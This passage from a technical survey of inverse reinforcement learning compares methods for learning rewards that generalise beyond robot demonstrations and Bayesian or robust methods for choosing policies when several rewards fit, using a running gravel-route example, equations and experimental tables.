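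### Judging a reward by the policy it produces

With a flexible reward, maximum-entropy IRL can learn a reward that is high along the demonstrated paths and uniformly low everywhere else. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the maximum-entropy objective and instead adjusts the reward so that a policy trained on it comes closer to the expert's recorded actions.

The algorithm has two nested loops. The inner loop runs the current policy, scores the states it visits with the current reward $r_\theta$, and takes a reinforcement learning step that moves the policy's parameters from $\phi$ to $\phi'$. In its simplest form, the step is

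$$\phi'=\phi+\alpha\,\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\sum_{k>t}\gamma^{k-t-1}r_\theta(s_k)\Big)\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The outer loop then measures how far the updated policy's actions are from the expert's in the demonstrated states,

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim D}\,\big\|\pi_{\phi'}(s)-a\big\|^2,$$

and changes $\theta$ to reduce this loss. It can do so because $\phi'$ depends on $\theta$ through the rewards in the inner step, so the chain rule gives the effect of each reward parameter on the loss. The loss is the one used in behavioural cloning, but here it updates only the reward. The policy still learns by reinforcement learning.

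Suppose a robot starts at 0 on a line and takes one step, and the expert's step ends at +1. The policy's average step is 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and it happens to try +0.5 and −0.5. With $\alpha=0.1$, the inner step moves the average to $0.1\,[r(0.5)-r(-0.5)]$. To bring the average closer to 1, the outer loop raises the reward at +0.5 and lowers it at −0.5, although the expert stopped at neither. Maximum-entropy IRL, with a separate reward for each position, would lower the reward at both of those positions and raise it only at +1.

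Szot and colleagues first compared the methods on a simple navigation task, in which a point must reach the centre of a square within five steps. The four demonstrations each started from a different corner. The maximum-entropy methods learned an X-shaped reward along the four paths, while BC-IRL learned a bowl that rose towards the goal from every side. The researchers then froze each reward and trained fresh policies on it, both from the original starting positions and from new, non-overlapping ones. The table shows the average final distance from the goal. AIRL is an adversarial method designed to yield a reusable reward.

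| Method | Original starts | New starts |
|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Exact maximum-entropy IRL | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Guided cost learning | 2.07 | 1.60 |

These averages come from three seeds, and for AIRL and exact maximum-entropy IRL the standard error from new starts is larger than the average. A policy trained on AIRL's reward for 15 million steps instead of 5 million came within 0.08 of the goal. AIRL's reward therefore peaked near the right place but gave the learner little guidance on the way there. In this task, BC-IRL's main advantage was that its reward was easier to learn from.

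Adding an obstacle made the result much less clear. BC-IRL's own policy ended 0.08 from the goal during reward learning, but a fresh policy trained on the frozen reward ended 0.62 from the goal when it began at the original starting points and 0.79 when it began at new ones. Exact maximum-entropy IRL ended 0.83 from the goal with new starting points, a difference much smaller than BC-IRL's standard error of 0.65. A simple hand-written reward for getting closer to the goal did better than the learned one.

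The evidence from two continuous control tasks is stronger. In one, a simulated arm with seven joints had to bring its hand within 10 cm of a target. The 100 demonstrations used targets in a cube with 20 cm sides. The hardest test used a cube with 55 cm sides, about 21 times the volume. A new policy trained in the larger cube on BC-IRL's frozen reward succeeded in 76 per cent of runs, compared with 34 per cent for one trained on AIRL's. Without retraining, the policy from BC-IRL succeeded in 48 per cent, and those from AIRL, GAIL and plain cloning in 35 to 38 per cent. Much of the benefit therefore depended on retraining in the new setting.

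The number of demonstrations made little difference. With only 5, BC-IRL's reward still gave 69 per cent success in the hardest test, and AIRL's gave 42 per cent. More demonstrations from the same small cube did not help AIRL, which suggests that its difficulty was poor coverage rather than sampling error.

In the other task, a three-fingered robot learned from a single demonstration to move each fingertip to a target. From new starting positions, policies trained on BC-IRL's reward ended about half as far from the target as those trained on AIRL's. The demonstrations in both tasks came from a trained policy, so neither task shows how well the method works with inconsistent human demonstrations.

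BC-IRL also limits the choice of learning algorithm because its outer loop has to differentiate through the policy update. This suits policy-gradient methods but rules out methods that learn action values, which often need less practice. One policy step per reward update was enough in the navigation task. The policy's learning rate mattered more than the number of steps. On the arm's original targets, learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.001 usually gave success near 100 per cent, but rates of 0.01 and above never gave more than 64 per cent.

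The outer loss compares actions only in demonstrated states, and it affects the reward elsewhere only through the states the policy visits while practising. If the robot practises in a room without gravel, neither loop provides any information about how much the reward should penalise gravel.

### Keeping what different demonstrators share

A reward can also fail because it reflects one demonstrator's habits. Suppose two people show a robot the way to a door, past a table. One gives 40 demonstrations, always passing on the left, and the other gives 10, always passing on the right. The learned reward favours the left because 80 per cent of the pooled demonstrations pass on that side. But this preference reflects who gave more demonstrations, and it may send the robot on a detour when the room changes.

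Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, keep the groups separate and penalise features whose link to expert behaviour varies between them. A group might be one person's demonstrations, or those from one set of starting positions or one version of the dynamics. The method assumes that all the experts do the same task well and at least partly share a reward. For a reward built from learned features, the loss becomes

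$$\sum_e\Big[L_e+c\,\big\|\bar z_e-\bar z_\pi\big\|^2\Big],$$

where $L_e$ is the ordinary IRL loss on group $e$, $\bar z_e$ is the group's average feature total and $\bar z_\pi$ is the average under the learned reward's own policy. The penalty changes the network that computes the features, so the network can reduce it by dropping a feature on which the groups disagree.

In the table example, let a feature be 1 for passing on the left and 0 for passing on the right. A policy that passes on the left 80 per cent of the time incurs a penalty of $0.2^2$ for the first person and $0.8^2$ for the second, or 0.68 in total before multiplying by $c$. No frequency brings the total below 0.5, so only shrinking the feature to zero removes the penalty. A feature for reaching the door incurs no penalty, because both people and the policy always reach it.

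Another way to handle diverse demonstrations would be to train the reward for whichever group it fits worst. Ovinnikov and colleagues argue that this can fit the reward to a single group's quirk, because the hardest group to fit may be the one that differs most from the shared goal.

They first tried the penalty in a grid world where three groups of very unequal size took different paths between the same two corners. Without it, or with an ordinary penalty on size, the learned reward overfitted the recorded paths. Their penalty produced a reward that reflected all three routes and was less tied to the larger groups. They compared the results by looking at maps of the learned rewards.

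The main test used five simulated walking and running robots, with ten demonstrations each. The researchers learned a reward, froze it, and trained a new policy on it after altering the robot or the floor. The table gives the average score under the true reward when they learned the reward with AIRL and then changed the robot's body mass.

| Robot | No penalty | Steepness penalty | Invariance penalty |
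|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

The researchers repeated this test with two other adversarial methods. Across all 15 combinations of robot and method, the invariance penalty had the highest average score in 14. The exception was the hopper with AIRL, where the steepness penalty scored slightly higher. Scores varied widely between runs, though. The invariance penalty had no significant effect on the policy trained alongside the reward in the original environment, so a builder who tested only there could miss its benefit.

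The main practical difficulty is choosing the weight $c$. Ovinnikov and colleagues tried values from 0 to 100 and reported the best for each robot, judged by the true reward. A builder does not have the true reward, and the best value depended strongly on the robot and the data. They could instead leave out one demonstrator at a time and choose the weight whose reward best explains that person's behaviour, but this needs at least three demonstrators and the paper did not test it.

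The formulation is also linear. It checks only whether changing the linear weights on the learned features would improve the fit in some group, so it may accept a feature whose relationship with expert behaviour varies in a more complicated way. Ovinnikov and colleagues suggest nonlinear versions, partly because the current one can be too conservative and discard useful features.

The robot experiments also tested a much simpler kind of diversity than experts with different preferences, created by adding random noise to the actions of an already trained policy. The penalty also cannot remove a habit that every group shares. If everyone passes on the left, that feature stays in the reward, and if nobody encounters gravel, $\bar z_e$ and $\bar z_\pi$ are zero for gravel however undesirable it is.

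### Planning less far ahead

Most IRL algorithms plan over the expert's full horizon when they evaluate a candidate reward. The discount factor sets this horizon. A reward 20 steps away keeps 82 per cent of its value when $\gamma=0.99$, but only 12 per cent when $\gamma=0.9$. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that planning over a shorter horizon than the expert's takes less computation and often gives a policy closer to the expert's.

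They attribute this to a trade-off. A long horizon allows many different policies to be optimal for some reward, so an algorithm can fit accidents of a small sample. A short one leaves fewer policies to choose from but neglects distant consequences. If the expert's discount is $\gamma_0$ and the learner uses a smaller $\gamma$, their bound on the lost value is

$$\frac{2r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}\;+\;\frac{\gamma_0-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\gamma)}\,r_{\max}.$$

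Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, $N$ the number of recorded state-action pairs, $|S|$ the number of states, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ the number of policies that can be optimal at $\gamma$. The bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. Its first term accounts for errors in the inferred reward and grows with $\gamma$. The second accounts for planning over too short a horizon and shrinks to zero as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_0$.

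The formula is of little use for choosing $\gamma$. With $\gamma_0=0.99$ and $\gamma=0.95$, the second term alone is $80\,r_{\max}$, while the largest possible value is $100\,r_{\max}$. The proof is also doubtful. The appendix of *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives an error threshold that grows with $\sqrt N$, but the threshold in the main result shrinks. The proof that a shorter horizon permits fewer policies treats the action with the highest immediate reward in each state as fixed. If the reward can favour any action in any state, even a learner that plans only one step ahead can reproduce any deterministic policy.

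The experiments are better evidence. Xu and colleagues tested two classic IRL algorithms on four grid tasks of varying difficulty, all with $\gamma_0=0.99$, and counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert. The best discount factor was below 0.99 in every task and at every amount of data. With limited data, errors typically fell as $\gamma$ rose to an intermediate value, then increased sharply as $\gamma$ rose further.

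But less data did not always call for a shorter horizon. The best discount was high when data were scarcest, fell as they became moderately plentiful, then rose again. Xu and colleagues suggest that with very few demonstrations, the learner needs long-range planning to extend what it has seen to neighbouring states, and this outweighs the extra overfitting. A fixed rule such as "halve the horizon when data are few" would therefore be unreliable, and they choose the discount by cross-validation:

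1. Set aside 20 per cent of the recorded state-action pairs.
2. Draw 20 discount factors between 0 and $\gamma_0$, and infer a reward from the remaining pairs with each one.
3. Train a policy on each reward with the same discount, and count its disagreements with the expert on the pairs set aside.
4. Keep the discount and reward with the fewest disagreements.

This did almost as well as choosing the discount with knowledge of the expert's action in every state. For a robot, setting aside whole demonstrations would be safer, because neighbouring moments in one recording are nearly identical and would make the check too easy.

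In Skalse and Abate's three-state example, a reward inferred under one discount gives the wrong behaviour under another, so restoring $\gamma_0$ when training the final policy could undo the benefit of the chosen discount. The tests measured agreement with the expert only in the original environment. They show that a shorter horizon can help in unseen states, but not that the reward learned with it would still work under new dynamics. The tasks were small grids with known dynamics, and results might differ on larger ones.

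### Borrowing demonstrations of related tasks

The expert may have shown the missing preference while doing something else. Suppose there are recordings of the same expert carrying parcels across a gravel yard, and they indicate that $g$ is about 3. A simple way to use them is to learn separate reward weights $\theta_i$ for each task, with a penalty

$$\frac c2\sum_i\|\theta_i-\bar\theta\|^2$$

that keeps them close to their average $\bar\theta$. In the room without gravel, the demonstrations place no constraint on $g$, so the penalty sets it to the value learned in the yard and the robot crosses the gravel. This is real evidence, unlike the preference for small numbers that made other penalties choose $g=1$. However, it assumes that the tasks share the preference. If the new load is glass and $g$ is really 10, the borrowed value is wrong and nothing in the gravel-free demonstrations would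 reveal it.

Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shared information between tasks to learn a new grid-world task from one demonstration, where single-task IRL needed hundreds. They then tried to extend the method to neural-network rewards through meta-learning, which trains on many tasks so that a few examples are enough for the next. They found serious limitations in the underlying IRL algorithms on multi-task versions of standard simulated robot tasks. The grid-world result is therefore weak evidence about what a robot could learn from a single demonstration.

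Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, take a different approach. The learner has a few demonstrations of the target task, many of related tasks, and an environment in which to practise the target task. It doesn't need access to the environments of the related tasks, which most meta-learning methods require. The reward has two parts,

$$r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})=d(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\big[p(s_t)-p(s_{t+1})\big].$$

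The first part, $d$, is a discriminator that takes a demonstration, a state and an action, and estimates whether an expert at the demonstrated task would act that way. Its positive training examples pair a demonstration with expert actions from the same task, while its negative examples use expert actions from other tasks and the learner's own actions. This way, it can learn what expert behaviour looks like across tasks and apply that to a new task with few demonstrations.

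The second part guides the learner back when it strays. The function $p(s)$ estimates how many steps separate a state from the nearest expert state. Training pushes $p$ as high as possible in states the learner visits, while keeping it at zero in expert states and letting it fall by at most $\zeta$ in one step. A state three steps from an expert state therefore gets at most $3\zeta$. If the learner later finds a two-step route from that state, the limit drops to $2\zeta$, so the estimate depends on the shortest route found so far.

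Liu and Zhang used $\lambda=100$ and $\zeta=0.001$, so each step back towards the expert's states earns about 0.1. With $p$ fixed and no discounting, this term is potential-based shaping, so the robot gains nothing from it by wandering away and coming back. Any preference between routes that start and end in the same states must therefore come from the discriminator.

The experiments tested the method on nine simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, with 2 to 25 demonstrations of the target task and 200 of each related task. Starting positions varied in every task, and the table's position and the presence of distracting objects also varied in seven of them. The results table compares the method's success rates in six of the tasks with those of the best of nine other methods, chosen separately for each task.

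| Task | Target demonstrations | Generalize and Guide | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | 2 | 97.0% | 50.2% |
| Cross a maze | 2 | 94.1% | 96.0% |
| Open a drawer | 5 | 94.1% | 66.4% |
| Lock a door | 10 | 57.6% | 52.0% |
| Pull a lever | 25 | 93.2% | 52.2% |
| Stack blocks | 25 | 61.6% | 25.9% |

Across all nine tasks, the method averaged 81.2 per cent, which is 24.7 percentage points above the best alternative for each task. Its advantage on the door-locking task is well within the uncertainty. A meta-learning method for IRL averaged only 11.0 per cent with the same training budget, which fits Gleave and Habryka's experience.

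Combining both parts of the reward worked best. Without data from the related tasks, performance in most of the environments tested fell to about the level of the proximity term alone, so the discriminator's benefit came mainly from that data. More related tasks did not always help. In block stacking, success improved as the number of tasks rose from two to four but not from four to eight, and in lever pulling the number made almost no difference. With 200 target demonstrations, the method averaged 85 per cent on five tasks, compared with about 70 per cent for standard methods.

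The learner practised on the same kinds of variation that it faced in the test, so the results show that it can cope with situations missing from the demonstrations, but not that it can cope with situations also missing from its practice. The related demonstrations also have to come from the same robot, with the same states and actions. Because the reward changes along with the policy, Liu and Zhang warn that the reward cannot train a new policy from scratch. If the dynamics changed, the robot might have to repeat the whole procedure.

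### What each method requires

Searching over horizons is the easiest method to try when planning is fast, because it works with an existing algorithm and the existing demonstrations. The invariance penalty makes sense only if the demonstrations come from sources that really differ. BC-IRL suits a robot that can practise in each new setting. Related tasks are worth using when a large collection of recordings already exists.

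| Method | Extra data | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | None | Differentiating through each policy update, then training a policy in each new setting |
| Invariance penalty | Demonstrations labelled by source | Several runs to choose $c$, then training a policy in each new setting |
| Shorter horizon | None | One IRL run for each discount tried, 20 in the study |
| Generalize and Guide | Hundreds of demonstrations of related tasks by the same robot | Millions of practice steps in the target environment, repeated for each new policy |

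## Choosing a policy when several rewards fit the demonstrations

The methods so far produce a single reward, which is partly a guess when several rewards fit the demonstrations. The alternative is to keep every reward that fits, along with its probability, and choose a policy based on the whole set. This can limit the harm from guessing a preference wrongly, though it doesn't reveal preferences missing from the demonstrations.

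### A posterior over rewards

Bayesian IRL dates from 2007, when Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined prior knowledge about the reward with evidence from the expert's actions. The prior $P(r)$ gives the probability of each reward before any demonstration. The likelihood comes from a model of the demonstrator, usually a Boltzmann-rational expert. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is

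$$P(r\mid D)\;\propto\;P(r)\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{e^{Q_r(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q_r(s,b)/\tau}},$$

where $Q_r(s,a)$ is the value, under reward $r$, of taking action $a$ and acting optimally from then on.

The posterior distribution over rewards rarely has a formula, so algorithms draw samples from it. A typical sampler changes the current reward slightly, works out the new action values, and compares the posterior probabilities of the new and current rewards. It moves to the new reward if that is more probable, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the new reward's posterior probability divided by the current one's. After many steps, the share of steps spent at each reward approaches its posterior probability. With the gravel-free demonstrations, the sampler would spend a third of its steps at each value of $g$.

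### Three rules for choosing a route

Now the robot enters a room with gravel. The short route over the gravel has a penalty of 2, 4 or 11, and the long route over the floor has a penalty of 6.

| Rule | Gravel route | Floor route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average cost | 5.67 | 6 | gravel |
| Lowest worst-case cost | 11 | 6 | floor |
| Smallest maximum regret | 5 | 4 | floor |

The average rule is the easiest to compute. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so planning once on the average reward, here $g=4.67$, gives the policy with the best average value. But the gravel is better than the floor by only 0.33. If the probability of $g=10$ rose from 33 to 38 per cent, with the rest split equally between the other two values, the robot would switch to the floor.

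The other two rules depend on which rewards are in the set, not on how probable they are. If $g=10$ had a probability of only 1 per cent, the gravel route's average cost would be 3.08. Both rules would still choose the floor, adding almost 3 units to the average cost of each trip to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing 5.

Randomising reduces average regret in the worst case. If the robot takes the gravel four times in nine, its average regret is 2.22 whether $g=1$ or $g=10$, about half the maximum regret of always taking the floor.

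### Blending the average with the worst cases

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, object to both extremes. Optimising for the average can produce a policy that does very badly under some plausible rewards. Optimising for the worst case can make a robot avoid an unfamiliar patch of red flooring because it might be lava, or a car refuse ever to merge onto a busy motorway. Their method, BROIL, lets the builder choose a point in between:

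$$\max_\pi\;\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\psi(\pi,R)\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[\psi(\pi,R)\big].$$

Here $R$ is a reward drawn from the posterior and $\psi(\pi,R)$ is the policy's performance under it. The conditional value-at-risk, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$, is the average performance over the worst $1-\alpha$ share of rewards. Ordinary value-at-risk gives only the threshold where that share begins, not how bad the cases beyond it are, and is much harder to optimise.

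In the gravel example with $\alpha=2/3$, the worst third is the case $g=10$. The gravel route scores $-5.67\lambda-11(1-\lambda)$ and the floor scores $-6$, so the robot takes the gravel only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.94. Counting the worst two thirds instead lowers this threshold to 0.82. If $g=10$ has a probability of only 1 per cent, the gravel route's average score over the worst third of cases is $-4.21$, so the robot takes the gravel at any $\lambda$. The practical advantage over a strict worst-case rule is that an improbable reward has little effect unless it is extremely bad.

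For a finite number of states and actions, BROIL is a linear program:

1. Draw $N$ rewards $r_1,\dots,r_N$ from the posterior.
2. Let the unknowns be the policy's discounted occupancies $\mu(s,a)\ge 0$ and a number $\sigma$. The performance under each reward, $\psi_i=\sum_{s,a}r_i(s,a)\mu(s,a)$, is linear in them.
3. Maximise

$$\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i\psi_i+(1-\lambda)\Big[\sigma-\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)N}\sum_i\max(0,\sigma-\psi_i)\Big],$$

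   requiring the visits to each state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from other steps.
4. Recover the policy from $\pi(a\mid s)=\mu(s,a)/\sum_b\mu(s,b)$.

For the gravel route, the three performances are −2, −4 and −11. Setting $\sigma=-4$ makes the bracket $-4-7=-11$, which matches the average of the worst third. Brown and colleagues report solving problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

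The builder must also choose a measure of performance, such as the policy's return or its return minus the demonstrator's. These two measures agree in the gravel example because the demonstrator's return doesn't depend on $g$, but they can differ when the return of the demonstrated route is also uncertain.

The first experiment had no demonstrations, only a prior. A factory chose whether to replace parts in an ageing machine. Doing nothing was cheap on average but had a small chance of being very expensive. With 2,000 sampled rewards and $\alpha=0.99$, the policy that optimised only the average never replaced anything. The policy that optimised only the tail always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in the two middle stages. Intermediate settings slightly reduced average return but greatly improved the tail.

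In the second experiment, a single demonstration crossed only white cells of a grid, so the penalty for red cells remained uncertain. The version of BROIL that measures performance relative to the demonstrator avoided red cells when $\lambda$ was small and took shortcuts through them as $\lambda$ rose. The other version took a shortcut through one red cell even at $\lambda=0$, because white cells might also carry a high penalty. LPAL, a worst-case method, also avoided red cells, but it was designed to match the demonstration's feature totals exactly and often failed to finish quickly. BROIL had better average and tail performance than both LPAL and maximum-entropy IRL.

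That comparison is biased towards BROIL because it scored the policies on the same posterior that BROIL used for optimisation. It shows that the optimisation works, but not that the policy would do better under a true reward. BROIL also needs someone to choose $\lambda$ and $\alpha$, and the demonstrations don't determine how much risk is acceptable.

### Training one policy against a set of rewards

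A linear program can't handle a neural-network policy. PAGAR, by Zhou and Li, in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), applies the regret rule to such policies without computing a posterior. Its candidates are all the rewards under which the best policy beats the expert by no more than a chosen margin. It then solves

$$\min_{\pi_P}\;\max_{r}\;\Big[\max_{\pi_A}J_r(\pi_A)-J_r(\pi_P)\Big],$$

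where $J_r(\pi)$ is the return of $\pi$ under $r$. The policy to be deployed, $\pi_P$, is called the protagonist, and a second policy, the antagonist $\pi_A$, stands in for the best policy under each reward. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Train the antagonist on the current reward.
2. Train the protagonist on the same reward, using both policies' trajectories.
3. Change the reward to widen the gap between the two policies, with a penalty if it no longer fits the demonstrations within the margin.

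Like PAGAR, adversarial methods such as GAIL search for a reward that is unfavourable to the learner, but they compare the learner with the demonstrations. PAGAR compares the learner with what another policy can achieve in the learner's training environment, which makes more sense when the demonstrated behaviour is impossible there.

The protagonist is guaranteed to be acceptable only under demanding conditions. The set must include rewards that clearly separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones, and some policy close to the expert's must have low regret under every reward in the set. Zhou and Li expect these conditions to be easier to meet when a task either succeeds or fails, such as reaching a target. Nobody can check the conditions without knowing the task's true reward, so Zhou and Li suggest starting with a small margin and adjusting it based on the results.

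The margin matters because the regret rule is sensitive to extreme candidates. If the set of gravel costs also included $g=100$, the best mixture would take the gravel 4 per cent of the time instead of 44.

In two small maze tasks where the agent saw only the area in front of it, adding PAGAR to two adversarial methods reduced the practice needed to learn a good policy from 10 demonstrations. It also greatly reduced the practice needed with a single demonstration, though this was tested with only one of the methods. When 10 demonstrations from one maze were used to train policies in three different mazes, PAGAR outperformed GAIL, a variant of GAIL and IQ-Learn. This transfer test is more relevant to brittleness than most tests in this field, although the agent did practise in each new maze.

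The results on simulated walking robots were weaker. PAGAR reached about the same final performance as the method it was added to, in fewer iterations. When the learner had only recorded data, average scores rose from 80.8 to 92.9 on one robot and from 113.3 to 121.0 on another, and did not change on a third. These gains are suggestive at best, because there were only four seeds and the baseline scores on the first robot had a spread of 17.6 points.

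### Measuring what the ambiguity could cost

Before deploying a policy chosen by any of these rules, it is useful to know how badly it could do. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define a loss $L(r,x)$ for making choice $x$ when $r$ is the true reward. They recommend the choice that attains

$$\min_x\;\max_{r\text{ that fits}}L(r,x),$$

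and call this minimum the uninformativeness of the data for that use. If the loss is regret and the robot must commit to one route, the gravel-free demonstrations have an uninformativeness of 4 in a room with gravel. In a room without gravel it is zero, because $g$ makes no difference there. The same demonstrations can thus be sufficient for one deployment and inadequate for another.

They use the worst case because their setting provides only the set of rewards that fit, without probabilities. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, applies the rule to the narrower problem of estimating how much better one given policy is than another. It finds the largest and smallest differences in value that fit the data, returns the midpoint, and reports half the range as the largest possible error. For the gravel route minus the floor route, the extremes are +4 and −5, so the estimate is −0.5 with an error of up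 to 4.5. Because the range includes zero, we can't tell from the data which route is better.

In a simulated road with three kinds of object, the researchers combined one demonstration with five comparisons between trajectories or policies. Under the rewards that fit this data, the difference between two policies could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL estimated it as 0.20, which could be off by at most 0.82, and the true difference was 0.39. Picking an arbitrary reward that fits could have given an error of up to 1.64. This was one small example, and Rob-ReL compares policies rather than finding one.

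### Averaging every reward that fits

In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) argue that worst-case methods can be too conservative and are often hard to compute. They prefer to plan on the average reward when there is no further information. This also minimises average regret, because the value of the best policy under each reward doesn't depend on which policy the learner chooses. In the gravel example, average regret is 1.67 for the gravel and 2 for the floor.

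Averaging over rewards requires a prior, and they show that the obvious one, in which each action's reward is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, is biased. If one door leads to a room with a single possible action and another leads to a room with three, the second door is more likely to be the better choice, because the best of three random rewards is usually higher than a single one. The prior therefore favours some behaviour before the expert has demonstrated anything. Their replacement prior is uniform over rewards whose long-run values and differences between actions stay within fixed limits, and it makes every deterministic policy equally likely to be optimal in the expert's environment.

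With this prior, the average of all the rewards that fit has a simple formula. For an optimal, deterministic expert it is, up to scale,

$$\bar r(s,a)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the expert takes }a\text{ in }s,\\0&\text{if the expert visits }s\text{ but takes another action.}\end{cases}$$

In states missing from the data, the algorithm gives every action the same reward, $1/A$, where $A$ is the number of actions. For a maximum-entropy expert who visits every state, the average is $\log\pi^E(a\mid s)$, and no sampling is needed. With a deterministic expert and 20 states to recover, the rarest of which appears in one run in ten, about 60 demonstrations are enough to obtain the formula exactly with 95 per cent probability.

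The drawback is that the formula rewards repeating the expert's actions. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, the researchers reversed the effect of every directional action, so that "left" moved the agent right. The resulting policies still tried to repeat the expert's actions in the states the expert had visited. This may be the best choice on average when every reward is possible, but it is seldom what a builder wants from a robot whose controls have changed. A builder who knows that only a few features matter should put that knowledge into the reward class. The method also works only on problems small enough to list every state.

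### How far posteriors now scale

The original sampler has to solve a planning problem for every reward it evaluates. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces ValueWalk, which samples action values instead. Calculating a reward from these values takes one step and no planning, as in IQ-Learn. Sampling is still slow in large problems.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) replaces sampling with a neural network called QVIRL. For each state and action, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the long-run value, along with a vector used to calculate how values are correlated. The values are correlated because adding the same amount to every action's value leaves the expert's choices unchanged, so those choices alone cannot determine that amount. Training makes the expert's actions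 probable while keeping the implied distribution of rewards close to the prior.

QVIRL was tested on 100 random grid worlds with five short demonstrations each, using ValueWalk's samples as the reference. Its 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward in 90.1 per cent of states, compared with 52.1 per cent for AVRIL, an earlier variational method. The table shows scores for policies optimised for the average or for the worst tenth of the posterior. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches the best policy under the true reward; scores on the posterior can exceed 100.

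| Policy | True reward | Average over posterior | Worst tenth of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, worst tenth | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, worst tenth | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| Best policy for true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

Caution helped little here. With QVIRL it lowered the average by 17 points and raised the worst tenth by less than one, probably because the network describes the extremes of the posterior less accurately than its centre. The last row shows that judging policies on a posterior, as the BROIL experiment did, can mislead. The best policy for the true reward scores poorly by that measure because it doesn't avoid states whose reward the demonstrations leave uncertain.

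QVIRL also works on larger problems. In a lunar-landing game and a motorway-driving simulator, it came close to the expert's performance with fewer demonstrations than the other methods, which caught up by 15 demonstrations in the game and 3 in the simulator. It is the first Bayesian IRL method shown to train from raw pixels. With 20 demonstrations of each Atari game, it scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn and 19.1 and 597 for behavioural cloning. The differences from IQ-Learn are within the uncertainty, so learning a posterior need not reduce performance much.

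However, nobody can draw reference samples for Atari, so its intervals remain unchecked. The Atari tests also did not include a risk-averse policy or changed dynamics. Bajgar and colleagues warn that the network learns its uncertainty only where it has data. They recommend adding states from the learner's own practice or from other recordings, since uncertainty matters most in states the expert never visited. They also used the posterior to choose further demonstrations, as the next section describes.

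### Assuming that the expert knows the environment

A learner may also be uncertain about the dynamics, especially if it has only recordings and no simulator. The usual approach fits a model of the dynamics first and then infers a reward inside it. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer the reward together with the expert's own beliefs about the dynamics, by maximising

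$$\mathbb E_{D}\big[\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)+w\log\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big].$$

The first term favours rewards and beliefs that explain the expert's actions. The second favours beliefs $\hat P$ that predict what happened. The weight $w$ expresses how well we assume the expert knows the environment.

A large $w$ makes the policy more robust. It forces the believed dynamics to be accurate wherever there are data. Elsewhere the data don't constrain them, and the first term favours dynamics under which the learner's own behaviour turns out badly. The learner therefore trains against something close to the worst dynamics the data allow, so it has little reason to enter unfamiliar states.

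In a small grid world, larger weights concentrated the reward near the true goal and made impossible moves rarer in the learned dynamics. Further tests used three simulated robots, with three data sets each, and 10 expert demonstrations. At least one of the method's two versions beat the existing methods in six of the nine settings and was close to the best in two more. The method did clearly worse on a data set that covered little of the expert's behaviour, probably because the worst-case dynamics were too pessimistic there. The more exact version was less stable in training.

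These tests used the robots' original dynamics, so they show robustness to gaps in the data, not to a changed environment. The algorithms also return the single most probable reward and dynamics instead of a full posterior. Finally, the assumption has to be true, and it was false for the expert who overlooked the short route across the gravel.

### What the posterior takes for granted

All these methods depend on the assumptions that define their set of rewards. In the gravel example, the posterior for $g$ equals the prior, so the average rule would choose the opposite route if the builder gave $g=10$ a probability of 40 per cent instead of 33. If the true value of $g$ is 30 and no candidate is above 10, even the worst-case rule underestimates the danger of the gravel.

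Missing features are harder to notice because they make the posterior look more certain. Suppose the only feature is the number of steps. The gravel patch then counts as an ordinary step with a penalty of 1, and every sampled reward gives the short route a total penalty of 2. All three rules choose the gravel because the posterior shows no uncertainty that would make the robot cautious.

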